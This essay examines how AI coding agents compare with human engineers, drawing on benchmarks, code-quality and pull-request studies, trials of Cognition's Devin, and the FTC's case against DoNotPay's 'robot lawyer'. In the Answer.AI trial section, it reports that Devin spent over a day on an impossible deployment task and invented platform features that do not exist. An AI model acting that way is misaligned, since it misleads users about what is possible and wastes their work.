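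Other benchmarks count the worst attempt. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives models the job of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses. The model has to question a simulated customer about what the business needs, build an agent, and submit it for testing on new cases. Each model does this three times per job, and its score on each case is the lowest of the three, so one build that doesn't work at all reduces the job's score to zero. The highest overall score was 59.1%, from Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code.

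Opus 5's score of 59.1% counts only the worst of three attempts, so a good applied scientist could get a similar score. If a human scientist built a perfect agent 85% of the time and a useless one otherwise, all three builds would work only 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Counting the worst attempt is a good way to measure reliability, which matters to anyone who will use the agent only once. But the result can't be compared with an average human score, or with a baseline that keeps only the successes.

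### Comparison with people in general

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a much broader group than professionals. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. These adults and the AI would be tested on ten mental abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning, with the same instructions and tools. The researchers would then report the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each ability.

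Adults who finished school are a reasonable comparison group for general intelligence, but a poor one for competence in a trade. Most of them can't write a working web application, so an agent could outperform nearly all of them at programming and still be worse than anyone a software company would employ. Burnell and colleagues say that a company deploying a system for a particular purpose must still test it on that work.

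Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go further and try to compare AI with everyone alive. They argue that "human-level" means little when each benchmark uses a different group of people, often whoever was easiest to recruit. Their remedy is a set of scales on which a question's level depends on the share of the world's population that could answer it:

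level = −log(p)

Here p is that share, and the base of the logarithm differs between abilities. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from existing test results, such as those from international school exams, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done.

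The scales would let researchers compare results from different benchmarks, which they can't do now. But for questions about software work, a world-population scale mostly measures how many people have learned to program. A program that one person in 200 could write would be at level 2.3 whether every professional programmer found it trivial or only half of them could write it, and an employer needs to know which.

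### Benchmarks without a human pass rate

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) chose not to report a human baseline in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. In their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, agents must build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. To pass, a spreadsheet must give the right answer to every question in the task and break no more than a few of the 100 or more rules of good practice that apply to it, such as keeping assumptions in one place. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

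They argue that the work itself should determine the standard, not how often some group of people meets it. A human pass rate would also depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had, and whether a colleague reviewed their work before grading. No choice of these conditions is obviously correct, so they think no single baseline would be a stable reference point. They also estimate that the longest task would take someone with at least three years' experience 33 hours, and a reliable baseline would need several qualified people per task, which would be expensive.

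The first argument works for a buyer who needs a correct spreadsheet and doesn't care who makes it. Britain's draft principles for automated vehicles similarly describe how a careful and competent driver behaves without giving a crash rate. But the benchmark can't show that agents are far worse than professionals, which is how people will read 16%. One of its tasks has 130 questions, and a single wrong answer fails the whole task. A person with a 1% chance of getting each answer wrong, about the error rate Panko reports for spreadsheet formulas, would get all 130 right only 27% of the time if the errors were independent. Poeltl and colleagues point out that each task has a correct model solution, which shows that the standard can be met, but not how often a working professional meets it.

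They are right that a human pass rate depends on the conditions, but that is a better reason to state the conditions than to have no baseline. They could have hired a few modellers to do a sample of the shorter tasks, some with a reviewer and some without. Comparing the two groups would also have shown how much of professional quality comes from review.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses experts' preferences instead of a pass mark. Experts compare two pieces of work and say which they prefer, according to Poeltl and colleagues, who consider this expensive and hard to reproduce. Preferences can capture qualities that a marking scheme misses, such as whether a report is easy to follow. When an agent's work is compared with a professional's, a result of 50% means that experts preferred each equally often, not that the two made equally serious mistakes. An agent that narrowly lost half its comparisons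 would get the same result as one that lost half by inventing figures.

Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the human baselines that AI researchers report. According to Romero and colleagues, the review found small samples made up of whoever was available, people and models tested on different questions, and no indication of how uncertain the results were. In a small sample, for example, if five people attempt a task and three succeed, the true human success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time could be much better or much worse than people. Even METR's study, one of the more careful ones, averages fewer than four successful attempts per task on the HCAST tasks it timed.

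### Choosing the reference human

Suppose an agent correctly fixes 70% of the bugs that customers report in a company's billing system. The weakest developer the company would keep after a trial period would fix 60%, the average developer at similar companies 75%, and a leading expert 90%. The system's current maintainer fixes 95% because she has seen most of the problems before. The agent is good enough to hire, slightly below average, well short of an expert, and a bad replacement for the maintainer.

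Comparing agents with the average worker suits claims about a whole occupation, such as how much of the industry's routine work agents could take over. It is a weak basis for handing a particular system over to an agent, because the average includes people the company would never have put in charge of that system. In reverse engineering, beating the average of all 48 people required only 4.3 points on RPC, while matching the best required nearly 7.

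The hireable minimum is the appropriate standard for judging the claim that an agent can do a junior engineer's job, but none of these benchmarks measures it. Researchers could measure it by giving the same tasks to new employees and checking later which ones their employers kept. However, hiring tests rarely check for things employers take for granted in a person, such as asking for help when a request makes no sense. An agent could therefore meet the minimum on every test and still lack abilities that junior engineers have.

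Comparing an agent with experts shows whether it could advance a field or do something that few people can, which is why TasteVal uses an expert baseline. That baseline is too strict for most purchasing decisions, since companies don't hire leading researchers to work on their billing systems. Sellers can also exploit the word "expert", which may mean the best of three people from top laboratories or a contractor with five years' experience.

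A company that wants to know whether an agent can take over somebody's work should compare the agent with that person. METR's maintainers show how much a baseline set by outsiders can miss. The person should have their usual help during the comparison, which for many programmers now includes AI. A test that bans AI tools compares the agent with a way of working that the company may already have abandoned. The person using the agent may also well do better than the agent alone.

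The drawback is that the result applies to only one company. A seller can't tell every customer that its agent matches the customer's own maintainer, because it hasn't compared the agent with that maintainer. To make a general claim, the seller would do better to name a professional group, such as contractors with five years' experience who are new to the code, and report what share of them the agent outperforms. It should also state how long the group's members had, which tools they used, and how many of them failed.

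## What comparisons of agent-written and human-written code found

Benchmarks compare agents and people on tasks that researchers set. Other studies compare the code itself, much of it from real projects, by counting the warnings that checking tools produce, recording which changes maintainers accept, or following code after a company starts using it. Agents do better than people on some of these measures and worse on others, and several of the results reverse when the counting method changes.

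### Warnings from checking tools

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared 507,044 Python and Java functions from about 17,000 public projects with AI versions of the same functions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (as of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the AI versions from a short description of what each function should do. Static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it, then checked every version.

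In September 2026, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo added 280,518 C functions in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, using OpenAI's newer gpt-oss model in place of GPT-3.5. They kept the earlier Python and Java data, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

| Language and type of warning | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
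|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java, defects | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C, defects | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In both papers, a function counts as "defective" if it has at least one warning of the first type. By that definition, 55.47% of the human Python functions are defective, but this doesn't mean more than half of them fail. The functions come from popular projects, and the researchers never ran them. A function with tidy code gets no warning even if it charges customers twice.

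One rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings about human Python code. It flags code that uses a part of an object whose name begins with an underscore, which by convention marks the part as internal. Programmers often use such parts deliberately. Human functions are also nearly twice as long as GPT-3.5's, so they contain more code for a tool to flag. The next table uses the study's totals and average function lengths to show how much this rule and function length affect the warning counts.

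| Python warnings | Human | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Per function | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Per function, without the underscore rule | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Per thousand lines | 118 | 95 |
| Per thousand lines, without the underscore rule | 62 | 92 |

GPT-3.5's code has fewer warnings than human-written code in the first three rows and about 50% more in the last, so a seller and a critic could each cite a row that supports their case.

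Improta and colleagues argue that a tool's false alarms cancel out because the same tool checks everyone's code. But they cancel out only if people and models trigger them equally often. Human code triggered the underscore rule 202,259 times and GPT-3.5's code triggered it 7,108 times, and the researchers acknowledge that this rule's false alarms don't cancel out.

The tools reveal more about the kinds of problems in each author's code. The most common warnings about human Java code concern complicated branching, which is typical of software that has grown over years. The models more often declare an input and never use it. In Python, Qwen did this 213,264 times and people did it about 27,000 times. An unused input may be harmless, or it may mean an option the user sets has no effect.

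The researchers suspect that the models' functions are short because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. If so, the tools flag fewer problems in the models' code partly because it does less, since a function that never checks whether a file exists has fewer lines to flag. The models were also at a disadvantage, because they were given only a description of the function, while the human programmers knew the rest of the project.

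The security results depend on the language. In Java, the share of functions flagged was at least twice as high for each of the three models as for humans. In C, human code had the most security findings, with 58,061 compared with 36,973 to 49,907 for the models, and it also had the most severe findings by count. But the human C functions were much longer, and per thousand lines, human code had about 8 findings, compared with 11 to 25 for the models' code.

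The models also differed more from one another than from people. In Java, tools flagged 27% of Qwen's functions and 70% of DeepSeek's, with people in between, so an average for "AI code" would describe neither model. These models are all old, but Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The tools flagged defects in its code for about two thirds of them. Those tasks came from a set the researchers had chosen for producing many warnings, so the result can't be compared with the 55% for human code.

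### Which changes maintainers accept

A project's maintainers judge code by more than its patterns. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer merges it into the main code or closes it. *AIDev* (2026) presents a collection of pull requests by coding agents. Its most used part contains 33,596 pull requests opened by five agents in projects with more than 100 stars.

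Maintainers merged agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular projects, according to a summary of the early AIDev results in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those, or about 46% of the total, went in without further changes. The same developers' own pull requests to the same projects did better. This comparison is stronger than most because it holds the developer and the project constant, but it doesn't hold the task constant, since developers tended to use Claude Code for documentation, tests and reorganising code.

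The type of task has a large effect on how often maintainers accept a change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged agents' changes to documentation and build settings most often, and their bug fixes and performance improvements least often. Suppose maintainers accept 90% of an agent's documentation changes and 60% of its bug fixes, and 95% and 70% of a person's. If the agent writes 80 documentation changes and 20 bug fixes, while the person writes 20 documentation changes and 80 bug fixes, the agent's overall acceptance rate is 84% and the person's is 75%, even though the person's rate is higher for both kinds of work.

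Acceptance rates also depend on which pull requests researchers include. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 45% for GitHub Copilot's agent and 83% for OpenAI's Codex. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only closed AIDev pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with certain licences. Among the 7,156 that remained, Copilot's rate was 68%. The paper warns that differences between agents may reflect where people use them rather than what they can do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests, for example, that Codex may get simpler and better-defined tasks. That would also help explain why maintainers merge its changes fastest.

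Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. In a hand-annotated sample, most rejected agent pull requests had failed the project's automated checks, duplicated other work, or been abandoned by reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 cases and concluded that merge rates reflect a project's way of working as well as an agent's ability. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, modelled the outcomes of 40,214 pull requests by people and agents. For both groups, characteristics of the submitter were most strongly associated with merging. A trusted developer who submits an agent's work may therefore get a better result than a stranger who submits the same code.

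A merge also doesn't always mean that someone checked the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was the reverse for changes written only by people.

### The same reviewers for both

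METR (2026) avoided several of these problems by showing agents' and people's work to the same reviewers. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 patches by agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. They also judged 47 human patches from the pull requests on which the benchmark is based, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, without knowing who had written it.

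The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of the 47. Since people don't get a perfect score either, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50% of the human level. On average, the models scored 35 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it, so nearly a third of the apparent gap came from reviewers being strict with everyone. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

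The human score is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so a model with a 34% rate would be at 43% to 63% of the human level. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

METR also warns that the conditions weren't equal. Human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments, but each agent had one attempt, so the study compares agents' first drafts with finished human work. Maintainers might also have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

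The maintainers' reasons matter to a buyer as much as the totals. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models did. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. A company building a temporary tool might accept those problems as long as the code works.

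### After merging, at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

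Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with the output of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. They also checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had instead grown from 35 to 61 lines.

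According to a footnote, the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, though the paper describes it as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that didn't merge therefore rose from 9% to 15%, or by two thirds. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, stayed level or fell slightly.

A flat revert rate is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had started to release code that obviously broke its product, its engineers would have had to undo a larger share of it. But customers could still see more failures at the same rate, because the company is releasing more changes. If a company reverts 2% of its changes and goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,090, its monthly reverts rise from 20 to about 42.

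It also misses faults that engineers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes were for old faults or for faults in the new AI code. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is weak evidence, because a colleague may have made the fix, or the fault may have taken months to appear.

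The paper found that AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely than other pull requests to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. A developer can usually undo a change with a single command and has little need for an AI to do it. The result therefore doesn't show that AI code is less likely to be undone later.

Review also changed during the study, which makes both rates harder to interpret. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A stable merge rate is weaker evidence of quality if reviewers have become less demanding, and engineers won't revert faulty code if nobody notices the fault. Even with careful review, the failure rate of the code that reaches users depends on both authors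 and reviewers, because reviewers decide which code gets through.

The decline in review may have more to do with who uses AI than with AI itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review could produce such a gap.

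Other evidence about merged code is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7% of the static-analysis issues that agents introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Without a comparable figure for human-written code, it's unclear whether that is high. He and colleagues cite research in which agents' code needed rewriting more often after merging, but also a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. None of these studies counts production incidents by who wrote the faulty code, which would be the closest thing to a crash rate.

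### Deciding who wrote the code

All the studies of real projects need to separate agents' work from people's, but developers increasingly mix the two. The AIDev studies count an agent's merged change as a success for the agent even if a reviewer corrected it first. This is common, since Watanabe and colleagues found that 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests had changed after submission. The AIDev studies also count code as human if a developer copied it from a chatbot without saying so.

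Hidden AI use tends to make the two groups look more alike. Suppose that 5% of human changes and 10% of AI changes cause a failure, and that 30% of the changes labelled "human" are really AI-written. The measured human rate would be 6.5%, and the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 3.5. If AI changes failed less often than human ones, the mislabelling would shrink that gap too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study, but this figure misses any AI use that left no trace.

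Better labels would not fully solve this, because people are writing less code without help. At He and colleagues' company, only about a tenth of pull requests lacked the AI label by April 2026. Those may be unusual changes, such as reverts and emergency repairs, and so a poor sample of what the developers could do unaided. METR and the Naples researchers avoided this shortage by using older human code. That code is more clearly human-written, but the people who wrote it worked without the tools most programmers now have.

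The agents change quickly too. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Improta and colleagues' human-AI comparison, published in September 2026, still includes GPT-3.5 code from 2023. Following code for a year after release would reveal faults that take longer to appear, but by then customers would probably be using a different model. The study by He and colleagues spanned three major model releases, and they couldn't separate the effect of each release from the general rise in AI use.

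### Where the measures agree and clash

The most consistent result is that maintainers accept agents' work less often than people's. It appears in the AIDev data, in the comparison of developers with and without Claude Code, and in METR's blind review. These studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that the result holds, at least for models released up to late 2025.

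The company that He and colleagues studied is an exception. After adjusting for author, month and size, its AI-labelled pull requests were merged as often as its other pull requests. Developers there probably tested and corrected the AI's work before submitting it, and by the end of the study period there were few unassisted changes left for comparison. This result is evidence about developers who use AI, while METR's is closer to a test of the agent alone.

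The studies disagree most clearly about size. In the Naples research, AI-written functions were about half as long as human ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research showing that agents' pull requests on GitHub are also smaller than people's. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the human ones. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-labelled pull request also had more changed lines than the median for the rest, 66 against 41.

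These results can all be true because the agents had different tasks. A model that sees only a short description may leave things out, while an agent that repairs an existing program may add more code than the repair needs. For the same number of defects, longer code has fewer defects per line, so that measure would make agents look better on SWE-bench and worse in the Naples research.

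## What happened when claims of AI engineers and AI employees were tested

Companies were selling agents as engineers before most of these comparisons existed. Some sellers give the agent a job title, while others quote a benchmark score, say how much faster it makes people work, or suggest that customers will need fewer staff, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| What the seller claims | Example | Evidence the claim needs |
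|---|---|---|
| A job title | "AI software engineer" or "AI employee" | Results for the agent and a named group of engineers on the same representative tasks |
| A benchmark score | The agent solves 14% of a set of tasks | Sound tasks, a repeatable procedure, and human results if the seller compares the agent with people |
| A productivity multiple | The agent fixes faults 20 times as fast | All the human time spent with and without the agent, including review and repairs, for work of equal quality |
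| Replacement of staff | Customers can employ fewer engineers | Staffing, output and failures over a long period, compared with similar teams that don't use the agent |

The San Francisco startup Cognition and its customers have made nearly all these kinds of claims about its coding agent, Devin. Users at two other companies published what happened when they gave Devin ordinary work.

### The launch of Devin

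Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), called Devin fully autonomous and a "tireless, skilled teammate". He supported these claims with short demonstrations and a benchmark score.

In one demonstration, Devin did a job from the freelance site Upwork that involved running a computer vision model and reporting the results. Wu wrote that Devin could do "real jobs" on Upwork, but did not say how many it had attempted or failed. One success shows only that Devin can sometimes do such work, which is also true of a weak programmer.

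The score came from SWE-bench, the benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the company tested Devin on 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, and gave it up to 45 minutes for each without human help. Devin solved 79, or 13.86%.

Wu compared this with the previous record of 1.96%, which made Devin's score seven times as high. But that record belonged to a language model that relied on a separate search system to find the files to edit. When researchers told models which files to edit, the best one solved 4.80%, so Devin's score was closer to three times as high. Devin could also run its code and correct its mistakes, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. Cognition acknowledged that neither comparison was exact. Even so, Devin was clearly ahead of earlier systems.

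Devin failed more than six issues in seven, but neither document compares it with a person, so a reader can't tell how many an engineer would have failed under the same conditions. A human programmer had fixed every issue in the benchmark, but an engineer who hadn't seen the tests would have failed at least one. Cognition found that its test required an error message whose exact wording the engineer couldn't have known. When Cognition showed Devin the tests in advance, Devin solved 23% of a sample of 100 issues. Some of its earlier failures may therefore have come from not knowing what the tests required, although seeing a test also makes a fault easier to find.

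Cognition also acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had trained on data from the projects in the benchmark, but pointed out that rival models had the same advantage. That answer is fair when comparing models, but not when comparing Devin with an engineer who had never seen the code.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Staff at Answer.AI, who routinely experiment with AI tools for developers, tried Devin for a month because they could find few detailed accounts of its use. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, while the other three were inconclusive. An appendix describes every task, so readers can sort the results by type of work.

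| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The trial began well. Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. Another staff member had it build a program for checking the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn, giving all his instructions by phone.

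Devin failed all nine tasks that involved existing code, which is a serious weakness in something sold as an engineer. One staff member asked Devin for a feature that compares user input with database values. He spent several hours trying to get Devin's version to work, then wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes. Three of the five failed modifications involved nbdev, a tool that Answer.AI uses heavily. A newly hired engineer might have struggled with it too, just as METR's outside contractors took far longer than maintainers on unfamiliar code. However, Answer.AI had given Devin extensive documentation.

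One inconclusive task tested whether Devin would recognize that a request was impossible, which benchmarks rarely cover. Answer.AI asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that Railway doesn't have. A competent engineer would probably have told the customer within an hour or two that the request was impossible.

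Staff chose the trial's tasks and judged the results themselves, and they counted one research task as a success although some of the code was wrong. Because the trial had only 20 tasks, Devin's true success rate on similar work could have been anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The trial also has no human baseline, because the 90 minutes is the only recorded time for a person doing the same work.

Devin's 15% success rate in Answer.AI's test was very close to its benchmark score of 13.86%. This is partly luck, since the tasks were different and the results came ten months apart. But a buyer would have predicted Answer.AI's result much better from the score than from the job title, which suggested a far higher success rate.

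Answer.AI's staff were more concerned that they couldn't predict which tasks would succeed. An agent that always succeeds with spreadsheets and always fails with databases can be useful, because its users can give it only spreadsheet work. If they can't predict which tasks it will fail, they have to check everything it does.

An engineer at another AI company, Liquid AI, got similar results from ten tasks on the company's chat application. In *Testing Devin* (2024), he reports one complete success, on the simplest task, and one partial success, at a total cost of $212. Liquid AI still kept its subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he explained that he had learned to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of the work, and to split large problems into smaller ones that are easier to test. At about $21 a task, an agent that does a third of the work can pay for itself, provided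 supervising it takes less time than it saves.

Both trials used versions of Devin that are now about two years old, so they are poor evidence of what it can do today. They are more useful for judging how much buyers could learn from the title "software engineer" at the time.

### Cognition reviews its own engineer

In November 2025 Cognition, which makes Devin, gave it a performance review "just like any human engineer". *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) began with a competency matrix, which sets out what an employer expects of engineers at each grade. Cognition found the matrix difficult to apply because human engineers tend to cluster around one grade, whereas Devin was senior at understanding code and junior at writing it. Employers can give a person a single grade because these skills usually develop together, but Devin's had not, so Cognition couldn't assign it one.

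According to the review, Devin couldn't take an ambiguous project from start to finish as a senior engineer could, and it usually did worse if someone changed the requirements partway through. Cognition recommended Devin for tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. This claim is much narrower than calling Devin a "software engineer", and much easier to test.

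Cognition also reported that customers had merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% the year before. Devin had probably improved a great deal, but its users, like the engineer at Liquid AI, had also learned what to ask for. Easier tasks would raise the merge rate even if Devin had not improved.

Devin's merge rate in public projects is a little lower. Amplifying, a website that tracks coding agents, counted 63,599 public pull requests by Devin over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, and developers merged 60.3% of them. GitHub had no record of a review for 95.1% of the merged requests, although some developers presumably read the code without leaving a comment.

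The productivity figures in Cognition's review are more impressive and harder to interpret. At one unnamed organisation, developers took an average of 30 minutes to fix a security vulnerability and Devin took 1.5 minutes, which Cognition calls a 20-fold gain in efficiency. At a large bank, Devin converted each file in 3 to 4 hours, compared with 30 to 40 hours for an engineer. Cognition doesn't say whether these times include human review. If someone spent ten minutes checking each security fix, the total would be 11.5 minutes and the gain would fall to 2.6-fold. That would still be a large saving, but it would lead to a very different staffing plan.

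A later claim has a similar problem. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz cut an eight-month modernisation project to eight days. *Cognition Launches Devin on AWS Transform*, an announcement carried by Business News This Week, describes what appears to be the same work as "originally scoped to take eight months". Eight months was therefore the planned time, and nobody measured how long people would have taken. They might have taken longer than planned, as all four companies that built Simula's system did, or the plan might have included time for meetings and approvals that the eight days leave out. The claim also doesn't include the number of people involved in either case.

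Wu has also claimed more broadly, according to AI Engineer, that AI's capacity to do coding work had been growing 16- to 64-fold a year for the couple of years before he spoke in 2025. Even the lower rate would mean a 256-fold increase over two years. The amount of software that companies produced did not grow at that rate. At the company that He and colleagues followed, AI increased merged pull requests by an estimated 46%.

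Wu has since criticised some technology companies' practice of ranking employees by how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they used. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, reports that he wants companies to measure output instead. This is sensible advice, and it applies equally to sellers' multiples, which should count finished work of a stated quality.

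### From engineer to employee

Devin is now a commercial success. Its maker, Cognition, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, and investors value it at $48 billion, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026). A Devin Bot manages a team of Devin agents on projects that may last days or weeks. It joins a customer's Slack messaging workspace as a member, remembers earlier work and contacts the customer's staff when it needs a decision.

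These features make an agent seem like an employee, and Cognition invited readers of its performance review to consider "hiring Devin". The features show how the agent communicates, but not how good its work is. An agent that reports to its colleagues every morning could still write code that loses customers' orders.

Cognition's descriptions of Devin's independence also vary. *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* keeps the original job title, and the company's home page advertises that Devin "ships production code on its own". But in the December 2026 announcement about Amazon's cloud service, human engineers review and approve Devin's changes before release. Both descriptions may be accurate for different customers, but only the second fits a rule that a person checks every change.

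Exame's *Vale a pena usar o Devin?* (2026), a Brazilian guide, concludes that Devin doesn't replace programmers. Devin's users need at least basic programming skills to write a precise request and judge the result. Cognition also says on its home page that "replacing meaningful work" is not its aim.

The closest claim to replacement comes from a Devin customer, Citigroup, where Shao reports that 14,000 engineers use the tool. The bank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors that Devin had made in-house development more efficient, and that Citigroup had cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year by bringing work in-house. The saving is real, but it doesn't show that Devin replaced 30% of the vendors' workers. Some of the vendors' work may have moved to Citigroup's own engineers, and the bank could have moved some of it without AI. Working out Devin's share would require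 knowing how in-house staffing, total output and failures changed over the same period.

### The robot lawyer

Advertising law partly substitutes for a competence standard. It requires sellers to have adequate evidence for their claims when they make them, a requirement called substantiation. If a seller lacked that evidence when it claimed that its product was equal to a professional, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the product is worse.

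The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a deceptive-advertising complaint against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Customers typically paid $36 every two months for help with matters such as parking tickets, contracts and small claims. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the company promised "ironclad" demand letters that applied the law to each customer's case. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the service astonishingly similar to human lawyers, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website for young people.

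The service asked for very little information. A customer who wanted to sue for assault described the incident in a short phrase and could then add questions or concerns. Whatever the customer added, the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply about account settings, then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features performed like a human lawyer. It also alleged that employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had not hired any lawyers to do so. The FTC therefore charged that DoNotPay's comparison to a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made it.

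DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. For 20 years, the company may not claim that a product performs a professional service as a professional would unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient by the standards of the field when considered with everything else known about the product, so one good result can't outweigh a series of bad ones. DoNotPay must keep the evidence that supports its claims and any tests or complaints that contradict them.

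The order covers many professional services besides law, including engineering and computer services, so it would also apply if DoNotPay launched an untested "robot programmer". The order doesn't bind other companies, but its wording shows what the FTC wanted from a company that compared software with a professional.

That wording depends on the standards and methods that a field accepts, so one could conclude that no seller can substantiate the title "AI software engineer", because software engineering has no accepted test of competence. A seller could reply that it had honestly reported its score on SWE-bench, a widely used test. The stricter reading seems more logical to me, but a regulator would still have to persuade a court that a popular benchmark was inadequate.

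The FTC also chose not to require any testing. A commenter had asked it to order audits before and after DoNotPay released its products, but FTC (2025) declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. DoNotPay could therefore comply by changing its advertisements and leaving its service as it was, since a substantiation requirement limits what a company can say about its product but doesn't set a minimum quality for it.

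### Why the lawyer was easier to test

The FTC had an unusually simple case because DoNotPay had done no relevant testing, so the agency never had to decide how good a lawyer is or how close to that standard a machine must come. Cognition had at least published a score and its method, so a dispute over Devin's title would have been about whether that evidence was adequate.

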